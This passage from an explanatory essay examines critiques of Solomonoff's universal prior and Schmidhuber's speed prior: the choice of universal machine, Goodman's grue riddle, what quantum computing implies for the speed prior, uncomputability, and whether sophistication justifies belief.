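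The priors don't have to be described in terms of length. M results from feeding fair coin flips to a universal machine, but the theorem allows other sources of random bits. Suppose the coin comes up 0 nine times out of ten. A program of ten 1s then has a weight of one in ten billion, while a program of sixty 0s has a weight of about one in 560, although it is six times as long. Yet using this coin with every universal machine produces exactly the same class of priors as using a fair one. Sterkenburg concludes that, in this theory, dominance is what makes for good prediction, and that it isn't clear what Occam's razor adds.

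He also questions why anyone who cares only about reliability would choose M. A plain mixture of all computable probability distributions is reliable for the same sources and, like M, is not computable. But it is easier to define, and its probabilities add up to one, whereas M loses some probability to programs that stop printing.

### Green, grue and the choice of machine

The free choice of machine is a problem even for someone who favours short programs. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, connects it with a riddle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and has already been observed, or if it is blue and has not yet been observed. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. People who think all emeralds are green expect the next one to be green, while people who think all are grue expect it to be blue.

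A sequence that starts with ten zeros might continue with zeros forever or switch to ones. In an ordinary programming language, a loop that prints 0 forever is shorter than a program that counts to ten and then switches. But on another universal machine, the basic printing instruction might itself switch from 0 to 1 after ten uses. The plain loop would then print ten zeros followed by ones, and a program for endless zeros would need extra code to undo the switch. If the extra code takes 50 bits on each machine, the prior based on the first machine favours a zero as the eleventh bit by about 2^50 to 1, and the prior based on the second favours a one by the same odds.

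The standard reply is that the disagreement disappears with more data. An eleventh zero, for instance, rules out the hypothesis that predicted a one. Each of the two priors gives every string at least a fixed share of the probability that the other gives it. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that each prior gives probability 1 to their predictions merging, including those about the entire future.

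"Certain" here means with probability one, and Sterkenburg notes that for any two priors of this kind there are some sequences on which they never come to agree. The short run is a more serious difficulty. The theorem gives no reason to expect a zero as the eleventh bit, and once it arrives, another hypothesis predicts a switch after the twentieth bit. Neth grants that long-run agreement may provide some kind of objectivity, but maintains that it doesn't explain why green is the more reasonable prediction now. An argument that some machines are more natural than others would help, but Neth describes the attempt in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* as inconclusive.

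### A world produced by an efficient process

Schmidhuber's case for the speed prior doesn't depend on guarantees for every possible source. It starts from a hypothesis about where our data come from, and has three premises:

- A deterministic computation produces everything that we observe.
- Whatever carries out this computation has limited resources, so it is less likely to carry out expensive computations. Each doubling of the cost halves the probability.
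- We don't know how far the computation has got, so we should treat our observations as a random sample of what it produces.

Together they lead to the speed prior's limit of 1/t on the total probability of data that take more than t steps to compute.

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs all possible universes. Such a programmer would sensibly choose the FAST procedure because it is efficient. We might even be an accidental by-product of a search for something else. At any given time, the fastest ways of computing a particular observer would produce most copies of that observer.

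The first premise is stronger than that of Solomonoff, who required only that the probabilities be computable and left room for real chance. Schmidhuber replies that no quantum experiment so far is evidence against a deterministic computation, and that we should assume nothing beyond ordinary computation until we have evidence that we need it.

The second premise is harder to defend. Schmidhuber had assumed the opposite in an earlier paper, *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, which states that "The Great Programmer does not worry about computation time". The same paper explains that creatures inside a computed universe run on local time and can't tell how many instructions each of their moments takes. A slow universe would look the same to them as a fast one, so they couldn't check the premise by observing how fast things happen.

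The rate at which successive phases become less likely is also arbitrary. Suppose that each phase is 90% as likely as the one before, instead of half as likely. The penalty for doubling the running time then falls from one bit to about 0.15 bits, and short, slow programs regain most of their advantage. Schmidhuber answers doubts of this kind by arguing that the speed prior still predicts well if the world's program is inefficient or runs on a different machine. That holds only if the speed prior dominates the true distribution, so his answer covers worlds in which long computations are rarer than he assumed, but not worlds in which they are more common.

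### What quantum mechanics would cost

The argument leads to predictions about physics. One is that the universe has at most about a one in a thousand chance of lasting a thousand times longer than it has so far. Another is that a fast pseudorandom generator determines when radioactive atoms decay. Schmidhuber admits that failing to find the generator within any fixed period wouldn't refute the second prediction. His prediction that large-scale quantum computers will not work well is easier to test.

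Quantum computers matter here because ordinary computers seem to need a very long time to simulate quantum systems. Known general methods for simulating n quantum bits, or qubits, on an ordinary computer take about 2^n steps, so each additional qubit doubles the work. Theoretical evidence also suggests that no fast method exists. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a quantum algorithm whose outputs no ordinary computer can efficiently sample unless the "polynomial hierarchy", an infinite sequence of complexity classes, collapses. A collapse would mean that only finitely many of these classes are distinct, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

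Recent experiments count against the prediction. In July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced quantum computations that were beyond the leading methods of classical simulation, with evidence that the answers were right. Greene (2026), in *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'*, reports that the claim is based on three experiments and that IBM invited others to disprove it. A better classical method could still do so, and IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* mentions a public tracker that compares such results with the best classical methods. In November, Hughes (2026), in *A new record in quantum error correction*, reported a failure rate of 0.0005% on Quantinuum's Helios processor, which suggests that reliable quantum computers may need far fewer qubits than expected.

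These results don't refute a narrower version of the prediction, published on the website Serious Science. This version allows that quantum computers may be good at simulating quantum systems, and predicts failure only for universal machines of the kind that could break cryptographic codes. A working quantum computer that broke such codes would refute it. Someone who starts with the speed prior S_Kt should not need overwhelming evidence to abandon the prediction. Simulating a 100-qubit machine by brute force takes about 2^100 steps, which adds a penalty of about 100 bits under S_Kt. If a rival hypothesis predicts that the machine will produce only noise, about 100 correct bits of output are enough to offset this penalty.

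The penalty is much larger for the universe as a whole. In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, Aaronson estimates that about 10^122 qubits are enough to describe the observable universe, if the cosmological constant really is constant. Simulating that many qubits with known methods would take around 2^(10^122) steps, which adds 10^122 bits to the Levin cost. Even if all the observations ever recorded came to 10^30 bits, a generous estimate, a program that lists them would have a Levin cost of only about 10^30 bits. The speed prior therefore gives this program far more weight than textbook physics.

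Schmidhuber would presumably reject both and look for a fast program that matches quantum mechanics wherever people have tested it. That position is consistent, but nobody has found such a program, and quantum mechanics continues to make correct predictions.

The verdict also depends on the machine. If a universal quantum computer could simulate n qubits in about n² steps, the universe would take 10^244 steps and the penalty would fall from 10^122 bits to about 810. Program length would change only by the length of an interpreter. The efficient-world argument therefore requires the further premise that the world runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one. We measure running time on ordinary computers because we happened to build them first, and it is hard to see why the truth should depend on that.

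Conversely, one could treat the existence of quantum phenomena as evidence that quantum mechanics takes little computation to simulate. *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?* raises this question with a thought experiment in which someone living in a simulation arranges for it to run a trillion times slower if the billionth digit of pi is odd. Without a penalty for running time, noticing that one still exists is no evidence about the digit. If each doubling of running time adds a penalty of one bit, it is about 40 bits of evidence that the digit is even. Hardly anyone would accept this as a way to learn arithmetic, which is another reason to doubt that running time bears on what is true.

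### Using a hypothesis and believing it

A much simpler argument for fast programs is that slow ones may give their predictions too late to be useful. Someone who needs a prediction by tomorrow can't get it from a program that takes a century, so it makes sense for them to concentrate on fast hypotheses.

This is a good reason to use fast hypotheses, but it is not evidence that they are true. Suppose that a forecaster has one second to predict the next bit. A fast program with a 1% probability of being right about the data's source predicts a 1. Its only rival has a probability of 99% but needs a year to make its prediction. The forecaster should guess 1, since the fast program provides the only information available. But the slow program might predict either bit, so the probability of a 1 is only 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5, or 50.5%. A forecaster who treated speed as evidence and gave the fast program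 a probability of 99% would be 99.5% sure of a 1. Both forecasters would guess 1, but the second would accept bets on it that the first should refuse.

In Schmidhuber's example of the practical approach, someone who can't compute M could average the forecasts of 1,000 commercial stock-market prediction programs. With equal weights, the average loses at most log 1,000, or about 10 bits, more than the best program. This guarantee holds whatever the length or speed of each program, as long as all 1,000 run in time.

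The practical reason gives little support to speed priors in particular. A forecaster with little time needs a predictor that is itself fast, and Filan and colleagues proved that neither speed prior is. Adding up the programs' weights is slow even when fast programs have most of the weight.

A program's running time is evidence for or against it when we know something about the source of the data. If someone generated a file on a laptop in a day, at perhaps 10^11 steps per second, the computation took at most about 2^53 steps. We can rule out any program that needs 2^80 steps, however short it is. This knowledge supports a time limit, as in K^t, more directly than a penalty that grows with every doubling of the running time. It concerns only that file, so it gives no reason to expect the same limit for data from other sources.

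### The uncomputability dilemma

The distinction between using and believing also matters for M, which is not computable. Sterkenburg considers a defence of universal prediction modelled on Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach conceded that induction might fail, but argued that it succeeds if any method can. Similarly, even if nature is not computable, any method people can use is. A mixture of all computable predictors loses at most a constant more than any one of them, so it does well whenever some usable method does. But the mixture is not itself computable, so people can't use it.

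In his version of the theory, Levin tries to avoid this problem by widening the class of hypotheses to include every prior that a machine can approximate from below, even those whose probabilities add up to less than one. M belongs to this wider class and dominates every member of it, so it seems to be both universal and possible to approximate.

Sterkenburg shows that M's predictions can't be approximated from below, even though M can. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) divided by M(x), and approximating both from below doesn't approximate their ratio from below. Suppose a machine could approximate the ratio from below. We could then write 1s until the approximation showed that M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. This must happen eventually, because that probability approaches 1 as the run of 1s continues. We could then write a 0 and repeat the procedure forever.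 A machine can carry out this procedure, so the sequence is computable, yet M gives the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 infinitely often. That contradicts M's reliability on computable sequences. Approximations of M's predictions do converge, but a later one can be worse than an earlier one.

Neth argues that the usual defences of M undermine each other. Defenders respond to the charge that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that the priors converge. They also say that people can use computable approximations, since M itself is uncomputable, but these approximations need not converge.

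The reason is Putnam's argument that every computable probability distribution gives zero probability to some computable sequence. Different distributions can give zero probability to different sequences. Neth's example uses a distribution that treats every bit as a fair coin flip. Putnam's construction, with ties going to 0, shows that this distribution gives zero probability to the endless run of zeros. Another computable distribution is certain of that run. After a million zeros, the coin-flip distribution gives a probability of about one in a million that the next 20 bits are all zero, while the other gives a probability of one. More zeros will never reduce this disagreement. Neth also cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one prior allows for something that another rules out, the first must give a positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards complete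 disagreement.

Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of M for some universal machine and some time limit, because one can design the machine to run only that predictor within the limit. This weakens the objection that fair coin flips are a poor approximation of M.

Only a prior that no one can use guarantees that the choice between green and grue will eventually stop mattering. People who use an approximation therefore lack that guarantee, and they also have to choose a method of approximation.

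Neth considers two responses. One is to accept only approximations that agree on what is possible. These would converge, but they would all rule out some computable sequences in advance, which Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid. The other is to treat approximations as calculating tools and M as one's actual beliefs, much as someone can calculate with 3.14 without believing that pi is 3.14. Neth doubts that anyone can have M as their actual beliefs, because plausibly any physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior. The comparison with pi also fails because we know how far 3.14 is from pi, but no general method can compute how far an approximation is from M's prediction.

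Solomonoff called his prior a "gold standard" that practical methods should try to approach. Sterkenburg asks which of the infinitely many universal priors one should approach, and what makes one approximation better than another in the short run. The theory answers neither question, and every approximation loses the universal reliability that made M attractive. He finds little guidance in the theory beyond the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. Li and Teng show that a good approximation makes only small errors on average, but the average is weighted by the universal prior, so the result reassures only those who already accept those weights.

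The dilemma doesn't undermine subjective Bayesianism, which treats a prior as a statement of one's assumptions that others need not share. This seems the best response, though accepting it means giving up the hope that one measure of simplicity is right for everyone. Favoring a short program can still be reasonable for someone who can say why the chosen machine suits the subject.

Speed priors are computable, so they avoid one side of the dilemma, but they are not universal. The choice of machine may be a bigger problem for them than for M. A program's running times on two machines can differ by a factor that keeps growing with the data, so one speed prior need not give every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. When it doesn't, the convergence theorem for universal priors doesn't apply.

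### Whether sophistication gives a reason for belief

Sophistication can't be turned into a prior in the usual way, by giving each string a weight of 2^(−sophistication). At every length, most strings look random and have a sophistication near zero, so the weights would add up to infinity.

Sophistication singles out the smallest model that belongs to a near-shortest description of the data. For the 1,000 flips with 100 heads, the 10-bit model that states the number of heads and the 474-bit model that contains the whole sequence give equally long descriptions. If we weight the models by total description length, they are equally probable, so the preference for the smaller one needs another justification.

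A reason to believe the smaller model could come from new data. Suppose the coin produces another 1,000 flips with about the same share of heads. Describing them with the proportion from the smaller model takes about 469 bits. The larger model only records the old flips, so the new ones must be quoted in full, which takes 1,000 bits. The smaller model is now ahead by more than 500 bits. But this reason for believing it comes from the new data, or from an expectation that the new data will resemble the old, and not from the model's size.

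Logical depth can't justify a preference for short programs either, because Bennett already assumes that the shortest program is the most plausible explanation when he reads depth as evidence of a long history.

Sophistication describes how much there is to learn from the data at hand, which depends on how much data there is. Suppose that the true model of a source takes 1,000 bits to describe and saves a tenth of a bit per observation compared with treating the data as noise. It needs 10,000 observations to make up for its own length. With only 2,000, it would save 200 bits but add 1,000, so the data would probably have a sophistication near zero. Low sophistication is therefore weak evidence that the source is simple, because there may be too little data to reveal its structure.
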